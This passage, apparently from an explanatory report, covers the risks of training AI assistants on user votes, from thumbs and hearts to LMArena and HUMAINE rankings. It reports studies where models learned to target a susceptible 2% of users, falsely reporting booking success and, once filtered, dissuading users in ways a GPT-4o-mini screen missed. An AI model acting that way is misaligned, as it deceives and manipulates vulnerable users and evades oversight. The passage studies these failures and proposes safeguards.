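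This is surprising because in the earlier examples a small group's ratings disappeared into the average. Here, the conversation revealed what kind of user was speaking, so training could raise the reward from susceptible users without losing any from the other 98%, whose clicks concerned different conversations. Removing the susceptible 2% from the pool would protect them from this, but a representative pool has to include them. The targeting appeared even when the text didn't describe the users as gullible.

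Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. They mixed ordinary safety data, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, into each round of training, but this was not particularly effective even when such data made up 75% of the total. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about success and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. GPT-4o-mini was less able to recognize this as harmful.

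Standard tests gave little warning, because scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely moved after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the differences in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the therapy conversations much safer. A random sample of 50 users has a 36% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. A test made of general questions also may not include the cues that set off the behaviour.

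The study doesn't show how many real users would reward harmful replies, because the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users. They argue that their result matters if even a small fraction of people reward such replies, which seems plausible. They also cite Wen and colleagues' experiments with real people as support, but those results are now in doubt.

Williams and colleagues think paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply. The model can learn tricks that work on the average rater, but it can't adapt them to one person's weaknesses. This argument for having contractors judge other people's conversations, as in Project Lily, applies whether or not the contractors are representative.

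### Votes on public comparison sites

Visitors to LMArena also judge unnamed models anonymously, although they write the requests themselves. A visitor reads two answers and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names and uses the votes to rank them. LMArena tells visitors that their conversations and votes may be made public online, so the votes can also become training data. Developers can test unreleased models there too, and LMArena says that they learn from voters "what tone feels more human".

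*Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes the site under its original name, reports that the founders expected voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and that they had studied helpfulness but overlooked safety. A high rank therefore shows that a model is popular with these voters, but it is weak evidence that the model is safe for anybody.

Voters' tastes matter if developers train for them. In a preliminary draft, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) estimated which qualities won votes in 2024 and 2025. Voters preferred a positive tone to a neutral one, though a positive tone is not the same as flattery. They also strongly disliked tentative answers, which is a problem for safety because an assistant that doesn't know a patient's weight or other medicines should be tentative about a dose.

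Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's rules made this kind of optimization easier for large companies. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could withhold all but their best result. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. In an experiment, raising the site's share of a model's training data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the researchers disclose that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the site.

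Arena, as the site now calls itself, disputed much of this. It said that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed requests and a language model as judge, so the experiment is not direct evidence about human voters. This objection is fair, because the experiment shows that a model can adapt to the site's requests but not that it learned to please voters.

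Part of the argument about data is over which models count as open. Arena complained that the researchers had put open models at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that release only their weights. The two add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

If a company privately tests many equally good versions, the luckiest one will look better than it is. Arena estimates this advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes arrive. On Arena's scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of decisive votes against an equal opponent, so luck alone matters little if the estimate is right. Arena also planned to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived.

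But new votes don't remove an advantage that comes from suiting the voters. If one of 27 versions is more confident and cheerful than the rest, and voters like that, it will keep winning with new voters of the same kind. Arena calls finding a developer's best model "a good thing", and it is if the voters' favourite is also best for other people, but neither the criticism nor the reply shows whether that is the case.

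Voters' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It rose even among votes with the same voter code, though one code may cover several people who share a network address. But the better model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

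A thumbs-down, like a "both are bad" vote, judges an answer against the user's own standard, which can change over time. Mixing clicks from different years could therefore train a reward model to treat a change in users as a change in answers. Chen and colleagues were able to remove most of the drift by measuring how verdicts on other unchanged models had moved in the same month. A developer could do the same by keeping a few old models in its trials, or it could rely more on users' choices between two answers.

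### Recruiting voters by group

HUMAINE uses recruited participants instead of volunteers. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. They recruited by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, required at least three messages in each conversation, and weighted the results to match census figures. All three work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells this kind of recruitment.

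Age made the largest difference. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from Mistral came second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 or over. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so some of the differences in rank are due to chance, but that would affect all three comparisons. If LMArena's voters are mostly young, its ranking may suit older people poorly. The site's public log doesn't record age, so nobody can use it to check this.

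The recruited sample was much less informative about safety. Participants called 65% of comparisons a tie on "trust, ethics and safety", but only 10% a tie overall. The models may have been equally safe, or the conversations may not have let any differences show. Most participants were looking for information, and the most common subjects included health, sport and cooking. Petrova and colleagues conclude that judging safety requires conversations designed for the purpose, such as requests for high-stakes advice.

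HUMAINE also has the usual limits of weighting. Its participants had all joined Prolific, and the researchers did not balance the sample by gender or education. But they know whom they recruited, so they can report where groups disagree, which is impossible with anonymous votes.

### Limiting and checking users' votes

The simplest precaution is to give users' votes little influence. At Meta, a weight of 0.1 on hearts reduced helpfulness much less than a weight of 0.3 did, and it produced no repeated goodbyes. The right weight will differ between products, so a developer has to try several. Han and colleagues also suggest counting hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness. In a weighted sum, enough predicted hearts can make up for any loss of helpfulness or safety. A minimum helpfulness score prevents this for helpfulness, and a developer could set a minimum for safety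 as well.

Developers can also use votes without including them in the reward. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, so a developer can send those conversations to trained raters to identify the problem. Some thumbs-up conversations need the same review. For example, a user will be pleased to be told that a booking succeeded even if it failed, but raters who can see the tool's error message can catch the false report.

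Checking votes against later outcomes is difficult. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. But people who already liked the product would both click more and stay longer, and an assistant can keep users by making them dependent on it. It would be better to ask a random sample of users, including those who had stopped using the assistant, whether the advice had turned out well some weeks later.

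Tests for sycophancy before release should include the users it is most likely to harm. Williams and colleagues compared replies to nearly identical requests that differed only in the user's described character, and found targeting that general tests had missed. A developer can write such pairs instead of relying on a random sample of users. Finding 500 users from a group that makes up 2% of the population would require a random sample of about 25,000, and most of those 500 would never mention the problem that makes them vulnerable.
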